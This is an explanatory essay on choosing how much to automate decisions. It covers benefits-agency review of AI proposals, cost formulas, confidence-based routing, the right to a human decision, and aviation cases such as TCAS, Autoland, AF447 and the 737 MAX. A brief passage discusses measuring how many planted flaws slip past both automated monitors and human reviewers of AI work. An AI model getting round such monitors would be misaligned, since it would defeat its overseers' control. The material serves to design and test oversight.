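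Planted cases test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so the agency should also reinvestigate a random sample of real files, including ones where the caseworker agreed with the system. It should report results separately for each type of error, such as wrong names and wrongly applied rules.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people using the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people working without it. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, the physicians in their study scored 81 percent with its help, failing the first standard. When the AI became less reliable, the physicians outperformed it but did worse than physicians working unaided, failing the second. An agency can check both standards by having caseworkers decide some of the planted files without a recommendation.

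Where software also checks the machine's work, reviewers' scores alone do not show how many errors get through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. A reviewer can correct nearly every error she sees and still offer little protection if the monitor never sends her the dangerous cases. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, adds that organisations should set thresholds in advance at which the machine must defer to a person. The benefits agency, for example, could turn off recommendations for any type of claim in which caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors, and have them investigate those claims from the original records.

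## How can the right level be worked out for a given task?

An agency can work out a suitable level of automation if it knows how often its system makes errors, how many of them its reviewers correct, and how many new ones they introduce. It should first find out which errors no reviewer could catch, because a reviewer's approval doesn't protect against those. It can then compare the expected cost of each level and consider whether the people affected have a claim to a human decision even when that costs more.

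Official scoring schemes, and risk tiers like Kandikatla and Radeljić's, are quicker to apply. But if a tier depends on risk alone, an agency whose reviewers catch 80 percent of errors gets the same level of automation as one whose reviewers catch 10 percent.

### Errors a reviewer cannot catch

Some systems must act within seconds, which rules out approval altogether. At the benefits agency, the bigger obstacle is what the caseworker can see.

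The agency can use old mistakes to test whether caseworkers can catch errors. It shows them proposals that were found to be wrong on appeal, on the usual screen and for the usual nine minutes, and tells them that every file contains an error. If they can't find an error when they know it is there, they are unlikely to catch it in ordinary work.

Suppose half of the errors are visible in the file and the other half can be found only by telephoning the claimant. A caseworker who catches 80 percent of the errors she can see will correct only 40 percent of all errors. If she had time to telephone every claimant, she would correct 80 percent with the same skill.

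The agency needs a different safeguard for the errors that stay hidden. It could show caseworkers the original bank statement, delay each suspension until the claimant has replied, or stop the system from acting on the kind of evidence that leads to these errors. If none of these is possible, caseworkers can investigate such claims from scratch, or the agency can openly accept the system's errors. An approval step would only add cost and make the decisions look safer than they are.

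### Comparing expected costs

The expected cost of an arrangement is its average cost over many cases. To calculate it, one multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this idea to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, their comparison comes down to:

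expected cost = P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

The better detector has the lower expected cost, which depends on how often it misses failures, how often it raises false alarms, what each mistake costs and how common failures are. Suppose the agency wants to detect faulty data imports. An automatic alarm misses 5 percent of faults and goes off on 4 percent of normal nights. A supervisor checking the totals misses 30 percent of faults but raises a false alarm on only 0.5 percent of normal nights. A missed fault costs £200,000 and a false alarm £2,000.

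The better choice between the same two detectors depends on how often imports are faulty. If one import in 100 is faulty, the alarm's mistakes cost £179 a night on average and the supervisor's cost £610. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the alarm's mistakes cost £90 and the supervisor's cost £70, because nearly all of the alarm's cost then comes from false alarms.

When a person reviews a machine's proposals, the calculation has to include the cost of the review and the reviewer's own mistakes:

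cost of an unreviewed case = H × p

cost of a reviewed case = r + H × [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s]

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *H* is the harm from a wrong decision, and *r* is the cost of a review. The correction rate *c* and the spoiling rate *s* are defined as before. The expected loss from an unreviewed case is the chance of an error times the harm it would cause. The expected loss from a reviewed case is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected harm from errors she misses and right answers she spoils.

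Suppose the agency's system makes 100,000 proposals a year, of which 2 percent are wrong. A wrong decision costs £5,000 and a review costs £20. Reviewers correct 40 percent of the wrong proposals but also change 0.5 percent of the right ones to wrong ones. Without review, the 2,000 wrong decisions cost £10.0 million. With full review, reviewers correct 800 errors and introduce 490, which leaves 1,690 wrong decisions. These cost £8.45 million, and the reviews cost another £2.0 million.

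The agency could also review only the 10,000 proposals in which the system is least confident. The table shows the result if these contain 60 percent of the errors, and if they contain only 10 percent, as a random selection would. The last two columns give the results for reviewers who correct 80 percent of errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions, 40% corrected | Total cost | Wrong decisions, 80% corrected | Total cost |
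|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | £10.0m | 2,000 | £10.0m |
| Full review | 1,690 | £10.45m | 890 | £6.45m |
| Review of 10%, holding 60% of errors | 1,564 | £8.02m | 1,084 | £5.62m |
| Review of 10%, holding 10% of errors | 1,969 | £10.05m | 1,889 | £9.65m |

With the weaker reviewers, full review raises accuracy from 98.0 to 98.3 percent, which passes the accuracy test described earlier. But it costs £2.0 million and avoids only 310 wrong decisions. That is about £6,450 for each one avoided, more than the £5,000 that a wrong decision costs. Reviewing a well-chosen tenth of proposals avoids more wrong decisions for a tenth of the money, partly because caseworkers see fewer correct proposals that they might change by mistake.

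Better reviewing makes full review worthwhile, although routing is still cheaper. Better reviewing would be worth the money even if it made reviews much more expensive. If telephone calls raise the correction rate from 40 to 80 percent, the agency could spend up to £260 on each of the 10,000 routed reviews before the cheaper reviews without calls became the better choice.

The £5,000 has to include what claimants lose, such as a home or a good credit record. An agency that counts only its own spending will include the full cost of reviews but little of the harm they prevent, so it will automate too much.

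The correction and spoiling rates also depend on the level of automation, so the agency can't measure them at one level and assume they hold at another. *Designing automation for human use* lists mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill as the main criteria for choosing a level. All four can change how many errors a reviewer catches, though the change sometimes takes months to appear.

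### Confidence-based routing

Confidence-based routing means letting the machine decide the cases it is sure of and sending the rest to a person. The two cost formulas show which cases are worth a review:

p > (r ÷ H + s) ÷ (c + s)

Reviewing proposals saves money only if they are wrong often enough that the savings from catching errors exceed the cost of the reviewer's time and of correct proposals the reviewer wrongly changes. With the weaker reviewers, the threshold is an error rate of 2.2 percent. The average error rate is 2 percent, so reviewing everything loses money. But suppose the tenth of proposals in which the system is least confident contains 60 percent of the errors. The error rate in that tenth is then 12 percent, well above the threshold, while the rate among the rest is 0.9 percent.

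If the agency couldn't tell risky proposals from safe ones, it would do best to review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for AI agents whose errors are independent. Even a poor confidence score can improve on this, because sending the least confident tenth of proposals to reviewers is better than no review once that tenth contains more than about 11 percent of the errors.

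Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, calculated how dividing eye images between doctors and an algorithm could reduce errors in detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors were wrong about 5.5 percent of the time and the algorithm about 4 percent. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the images, and leaving easy images to it freed doctors to give more opinions on the hard ones. The calculations used judgements that doctors had already made, so they do not show how doctors would perform if they saw only hard cases.

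#### Comparing the machine with the person

The machine's confidence alone is an imperfect guide to which cases should go to a person. Raghu and colleagues rank cases by the difference between the person's expected error and the machine's. If a scanned letter is illegible, the system's confidence will be low, but the caseworker may not be able to read the letter either. The system's confidence may be very high for the claimant who is holding her brother's funeral money, even though the caseworker would discover the mistake with one phone call.

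Researchers on *learning to defer* try to build this comparison into the machine. They train a model either to answer or to pass the case on, using information about how a particular expert performs. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, expect the largest gains when the model has limited data or capacity and can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. They add that the expert may have information missing from the model's input, which makes it hard for the model to defer in the right cases. The funeral money is an example of this, so the agency should let claimants request a review instead of relying only on the system to pass cases on.

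#### Testing the score

A score can be useful for ranking cases without being a true probability. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) found this in software that judges the sentiment of texts, where the match between confidence and accuracy varied between datasets. An agency needs only a good ranking to review the least confident 10 percent of cases, but to apply the 2.2 percent cut-off it needs to know how often proposals with a given score are wrong.

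The advance check should also count errors made with high confidence, because routing by confidence will never send those to a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) routes by confidence when AI models compare answers, passing doubtful comparisons to a stronger model. When the cut-off was chosen using 384 labelled comparisons instead of 96, the system typically had to pass on 13 percent of comparisons instead of 32 percent, and at lower risk. Checking more cases in advance can therefore reduce the number of reviews needed later.

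Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a method for deciding which answers need no review when one AI model writes them and another scores them. Experts check the pilot answers that a release rule would have let through. The rule passes only if it makes so few errors that a rule with an unacceptable error rate would rarely do as well. For a single rule, 59 checked answers without an error would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it errs less than 5 percent of the time, because a rule with a 5 percent error rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. Comparing many rules takes more evidence because a bad one is more likely to pass by luck, and the method corrects for this.

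In a test of the method on questions about financial reports, the share of answers that the system could release without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent as experts checked more pilot answers, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 percent limit on errors or released no more than 1.3 percent of the answers. A stricter threshold doesn't guarantee fewer errors among released answers, because the system may keep revising until a different wrong answer gets a high score.

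#### What is left for people as AI improves

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, calculated the best policy for routing fact-checking cases to AI or to people, then tested it. They asked 1,501 people recruited online to judge statements based on Wikipedia, and showed them the AI model GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each was true. People who decided every case with this help were right 73.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. The calculated best policy let GPT-4o decide when its estimate was below 33 or above 69 percent, and left the rest to people. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1 percent. In a second experiment, which tested five policies, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

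People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was most uncertain. They would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's confident estimates. When the AI was undecided, people did better than it did, and hiding its estimate in those cases would have lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The researchers then repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. Alone, it was right 86.4 percent of the time. Letting people decide every case with its help would lower that to 83.0 percent, if they responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The best policy would still send 13.9 percent of the statements to people but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation.

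A gain that small can still be worth paying for. In 100,000 decisions, it would avoid about 400 errors. At £20 each, 13,900 reviews would cost about £700 per error avoided, far less than the £5,000 harm from a wrong decision at the agency. However, the participants were amateurs, and trained caseworkers might produce a larger or smaller gain.

As human time becomes more expensive, people should handle fewer cases. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) found this in data on radiologists and an AI. When the radiologists' time cost nothing, the best policy used them and did slightly better than any single arrangement. Once their time was expensive enough, the best policy used only the AI.

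### What changes the answer

More severe harm makes reviews more worthwhile, but it doesn't always justify reviewing everything. In the benefits example, full review becomes cheaper than no review once a wrong decision costs more than about £6,450. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, routing is cheaper than full review at any level of harm, and cheaper than no review once a wrong decision costs more than about £460. Among the 90,000 confident proposals, the weaker reviewers would correct 320 errors and spoil 446 right answers. Reviewing these proposals would therefore add 126 wrong decisions, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if reviews were free. The answer changes if most of the 446 are overpayments and most of the 320 are wrongful suspensions, which do more harm.

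*Reversibility* lowers the harm, provided somebody reverses the decision. Suppose a wrongful suspension does £1,000 of harm if the agency corrects it within a week and £5,000 if it doesn't. If half the claimants get a quick correction, the average harm is £3,000 and fewer reviews are worth their cost. But the claimants least able to appeal may be those who lose most. Appeals can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved, and persuading people to raise them.

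A larger *volume* of cases would not change which arrangement is cheapest if the agency could hire equally good reviewers at the same price, because every cost would rise in proportion. In practice, the same six caseworkers often get more files and catch fewer errors in each. Time spent on safe files then leaves less for risky ones. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who rechecks reliable code and has less time for the fragile part.

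*Correlated errors* can occur together, for example after a faulty data import, and overwhelm reviewers when review is most needed. They also make a second AI less useful as a check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 errors that an AI judge had made with high confidence on one dataset. Three other AI models repeated its wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about 18. Errors can also build on one another if a system uses its own earlier results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows that reviewing some of an agent's actions can then be the cheapest option, even where reviewing each one would cost more than the harm it might do alone.

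*Changed conditions* can make all the measurements out of date. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the AI models and the rules for running them stay the same and later tasks resemble the pilot tasks. After a new benefits law or a software update, the agency should therefore send more cases to people until it has repeated its tests. It also needs to keep checking a random sample of the cases it no longer routinely reviews. It would normally find about one error in 100 confident proposals, so ten would be a clear warning.

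*Adversaries* can make routing fail even if the system doesn't change. A fraudster who learns which claims the system approves with high confidence can make false claims resemble them. The claims that skip review then contain more errors than they did in testing. Random checks help here too, because a fraudster can't be sure of avoiding them.

### When one error can be catastrophic

Comparing expected costs doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a steady stream of small losses with the same average. Suppose one arrangement costs £10 million every year, while another has a 1 percent chance each year of costing £208 million and otherwise costs £8 million. Both average £10 million a year. But the second could ruin the agency and thousands of claimants at once, and it has a 90 percent chance of looking cheaper in every year of a ten-year trial.

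Ordinary tests also include too few decisions to rule out rare disasters. If 1,000 test decisions produce no catastrophe, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 in 100,000 decisions. If an agency enters zero in its cost calculation because it has never seen a catastrophe, it is assuming a value for the rate it most needs to find out.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One, from decision theory, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is very cautious and ignores how likely each outcome is. A more practical approach is to set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, reject every arrangement that exceeds it, and choose the cheapest of the rest.

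Human approval helps to meet such a limit only if reviewers can catch the catastrophic error in particular. Restricting the system may work better. If it can suspend no more than 50 claims a day without a supervisor's consent, a faulty import can wrongly suspend at most 50 overnight, rather than 9,000.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people argue that a person facing a serious decision has a claim to a human decision-maker whatever the calculation shows. The argument can be set out like this:

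1. A decision that may seriously harm someone should respect her as an individual, rest on reasons she can answer, leave room for mercy and have somebody who is accountable for it.
2. Only a human decision-maker can provide these things.
3. People are owed them even when a machine would be cheaper or more accurate.
4. People facing such decisions therefore have a right to a human decision.

*Respect* is the most common ground for the claim. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) explains that treating people as mere objects can violate their dignity. It adds that fully automated decisions usually take no further account of the person's situation, although people who make decisions from data also treat others as numbers. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more specifically that before applying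 a rule drawn from data, a decision-maker must rule out that this person is an exception, taking more care the greater the risk of harm. This doesn't entitle the person to a favourable result. A caseworker who reads only the system's summary fails to meet this demand, while a system that asks the claimant about her circumstances before suspending payment might partly meet it.

The demand for *reasons* requires more than a printed explanation. It requires the kind of hearing described earlier, which could take place after the machine makes its proposal. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observes that people already take part in every machine decision because they design and train the system, and concludes that the right must concern when a human gets involved. On this view, a hearing before the suspension takes effect could satisfy the right.

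The strongest argument for requiring a human decision is mercy. An official may see that a rule applies and still decide that enforcing it would be cruel. Solove and Matsumi (2024), writing in the Fordham Law Review, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, agrees that machines should not make morally charged judgements. But mercy can be unfair if officials show it mostly to people like themselves. Many decisions are also only partly moral. The agency could automate the factual question of whether a claimant had undeclared income, and leave a person to decide whether to recover the money from a grieving woman.

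*Accountability* requires someone who can answer for the decision and correct it. That could be the head of the agency, who chose the system and can switch it off. A caseworker with nine minutes per file has less real control, so having her approve each decision adds little accountability.

The main objection is to the third premise, that accuracy should not override the claim, because less accurate human decisions also wrong people. If caseworkers would be wrong in 4 percent of cases and the system in 2 percent, having humans decide all 100,000 claims would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions. Each of those claimants also deserves respect as an individual, and a claimant who loses the rent money is not treated with more respect because a human made the mistake. Solove and Matsumi themselves accept that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

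Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool in 2018 that was highly effective at identifying defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the decision process, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right, and instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, with protections for fair procedure, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that public preference for human decisions may fade.

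Defenders of the right to a human decision can answer that only people who ask for one need get one, so those who prefer the machine's accuracy can keep it. This works for benefits, where the claimant bears most of the risk of a worse decision. It works less well for water pipes, because a household that insists on human judgement may take digging crews that another household needs.

A more accurate system also doesn't help the people it gets wrong unless someone investigates. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case supports a right to an investigation by someone with the time and authority to do it, which requires more than having a person sign every letter but less than having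 a person decide every case.

The benefits agency could afford this. Suppose 2,000 claimants a year ask for a hearing before their payments stop, and each hearing costs £200. That adds £400,000 to the £8.02 million cost of routing, for a total of £8.42 million. This is still less than the £10.0 million cost of letting the system decide alone, even if the hearings correct no additional errors.

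## How has aviation set the level?

Aviation regulators approve each function separately, so one aircraft can combine several levels of automation. An airliner's autopilot holds altitude for hours by itself. Its collision-avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend, which the pilots must follow. If a passenger falls ill, the pilots decide whether to divert. A function's authority depends mainly on how bad its failure would be and whether a pilot could correct it in time.

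### Severity and failure rates

To get a large airliner approved, the manufacturer has to work out how each system could fail and classify each failure by its effect on the flight. European and American guidance then limits how often failures in each class may occur:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
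| Major | Much more work, or a significantly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them:

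(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Each catastrophic failure may therefore happen at most once in a billion flight hours, so that all 100 such failures together cause no more accidents than system failures did in the past. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

The classification depends partly on what the pilots can do. If they can easily notice and correct a fault, it may count as major. If nobody could react in time, the same fault may count as catastrophic, and the system has to be 10,000 times more reliable. When an airliner lands itself in thick fog, for example, the pilots may not see the runway early enough to take over. Airliners that land in the worst visibility therefore carry duplicate equipment that can finish the landing after a fault.

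A wrong assumption about the pilots can make an unsafe system look acceptable. If a manufacturer expects pilots to correct 99 of 100 failures and they correct only 90, ten times as many failures end in an accident as it expected.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by test flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and check that the backups don't share a weakness. This doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. Regulators therefore require stricter development and testing for software whose failure would do more harm.

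### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller handling both from Switzerland was working two stations alone, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS instruction,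 which was to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had gone against TCAS. They also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

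Putting the machine first makes sense here because the controller has less information than TCAS. His radar picture updates only every few seconds, and at Überlingen he didn't know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. The two manoeuvres also work only as a pair. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a benefits system spoils one decision, but a pilot who overrides TCAS can also make the other crew's correct manoeuvre fatal. Obeying an unnecessary warning usually requires only a small change of altitude.

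The rule change took away nearly all of the pilots' freedom to refuse, but TCAS stayed at level 4 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale because it still suggests one action and leaves the pilots to carry it out.

### Systems that take over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

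Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so they would soon want to switch off a system that pulled the aircraft up early. The designers therefore made the system wait until the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. As a result, it rarely interrupts a manoeuvre that would have ended safely. Pilots can also override it. In 2016, the system rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity.

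Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, goes further and completes the flight. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that more than 2,500 aircraft now have it. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a certain time. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts emergency messages, lands and shuts down the engines.

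Garmin Autoland had only one recorded use in a real emergency by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (AIN, 2025) describes how a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on 20 December 2025 while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly, but Autoland had started by itself. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed, so they left the system on and watched it, ready to take over. It landed them safely near Denver.

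Meanwhile, Autoland was falsely announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The tower treated the aircraft as unable to communicate and held other traffic away from the airport. This did no harm, but a system that takes over can mislead people on the ground about who is in control.

One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. The argument for Autoland depends more on what would happen without it. A passenger beside an unconscious pilot would almost certainly die, so even an imperfect system is a great improvement. The two pilots over Colorado could have flown the aircraft themselves, so Autoland helped them only if it was safer than they were in those conditions. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch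 the system off, which matters because the automatic trigger can't reliably distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who can still fly.

### What designers expected crews to notice

Most airliner systems depend on the crew to recognise a failure and respond correctly. Two well-known disasters happened when crews did not respond as the designers had assumed.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The design relied on the pilots to quickly notice the unreliable speeds, keep the aircraft steady and apply a procedure they had learned. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and within about a minute the aircraft was stalling. The speed readings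 were wrong for no more than about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without any of the pilots mentioning it. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the reading as invalid, and came back when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They concluded that warning design and pilot training could not be relied on to produce the expected response. This fits the earlier finding that airline pilots have more trouble recognising a failed instrument than flying by hand.

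The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because its software took an action that the pilots had to stop. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail.

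Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The Lion Air captain countered the software's nose-down movements more than 20 times, but it kept repeating them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the faulty sensor behind it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that the sensor would set off, which made the fault look much easier to diagnose than it was.

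The "major" rating also allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had assumed that crews might not respond in time, the failure could have counted as catastrophic, and the rules would have prohibited that design. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counteract by pulling back. Pilots also receive simulator training, but the main changes reduced what the software could do before anyone noticed a fault.

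### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

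*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would change if one of two pilots were asleep. The researchers first listed what the two pilots do in situations ranging from a routine handover to a fire. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic simulators. The simulated periods with one pilot alone lasted up to 150 minutes, including time for the sleeper to wake up and hear a briefing. Pilots may already nap in their seats, but for no more than 45 minutes.

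#### What the second pilot adds

The biggest difficulty was noticing that the lone pilot could no longer fly. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a fellow pilot's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of it. Software that watches the controls for mistakes doesn't help much during cruise, because even a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might not notice subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

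Aviation medicine has a way of estimating what the second pilot is worth. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly if his yearly risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent, which is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation could cause a crash during about a tenth of the flight, mainly near the ground, and that the other pilot would fail to take over safely one time in 100:

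10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

The risk per flight hour that a pilot's incapacitation causes a crash is the risk of incapacitation, multiplied by the share of the flight in which incapacitation is critical and by the chance that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft. Without a second pilot or an equally good replacement, the result is 100 times higher. The manufacturers' proposal is less dangerous than flying without a second pilot because it applies only in the cruise, when an autopilot can keep the aircraft steady while the other pilot wakes up.

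Accident figures from the 1980s also show the value of a second pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled US airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The charter aircraft were probably smaller and less automated, so the contrast may exaggerate what a second pilot would add today.

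Subtle incapacitation may also be a bigger problem than sudden collapse. In the survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the one-in-a-million rate behind the 1% rule. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers seem to include ordinary severe tiredness, but that is still relevant because a pilot alone at night would have to resist it. In the simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

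#### What the sleeper can do

The sleeping pilot cannot take over immediately. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, although the effect varies and the simulator experiment found no measurable drop in performance. Many pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept a newly woken colleague out of decisions during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

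The lone pilot also has no one to check his decisions. One participant in the experiments initially chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency, and the error was noticed only after the second pilot had returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the lone pilot has to stay in his seat.

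One result favoured the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a single-pilot period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment left out the most dangerous few minutes. It also had few participants.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit design, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This doesn't mean the researchers showed the proposal to be unsafe. Manufacturers have to prove that a new arrangement is as safe as the old one, and they had not given the researchers details of their planned monitoring and briefing systems.

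#### The dispute over the proposal

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. Supporters also say that pilots would get more opportunities to rest. The study couldn't establish whether pilots would be less tired overall, because the pilot who stays awake has a harder job. It also predicted no savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on working hours.

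In 2025, federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) rejected the idea in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for ICAO. They argue that the idea exists to reduce labour costs and doesn't solve any safety problem, and that young pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight. The federations have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs. Their claim that automation cannot replace the second pilot also goes further than the study, which found only that nobody has yet shown that it can. But their main safety concerns match the hazards Rutten and colleagues identified.

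An earlier EASA roadmap, described in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, included the possibility of large airliners flying with one pilot by 2030 and none by 2035. EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce a "smart cockpit", which would monitor the pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, on flights that still have two pilots. It would consider removing a pilot only after the technology had been shown to work on those flights, where the second pilot could notice if an alertness monitor failed.

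### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

Conventional autopilots follow rules that engineers have written, whereas many AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. A single billion-hour target doesn't settle how to approve them, because nobody can trace each output to a written requirement. EASA has therefore been developing separate guidance. In a paper for a regional conference, EASA (2026) sets out four levels, and a blog summary of its latest draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the subdivisions:

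| Level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Doesn't interact with it directly |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
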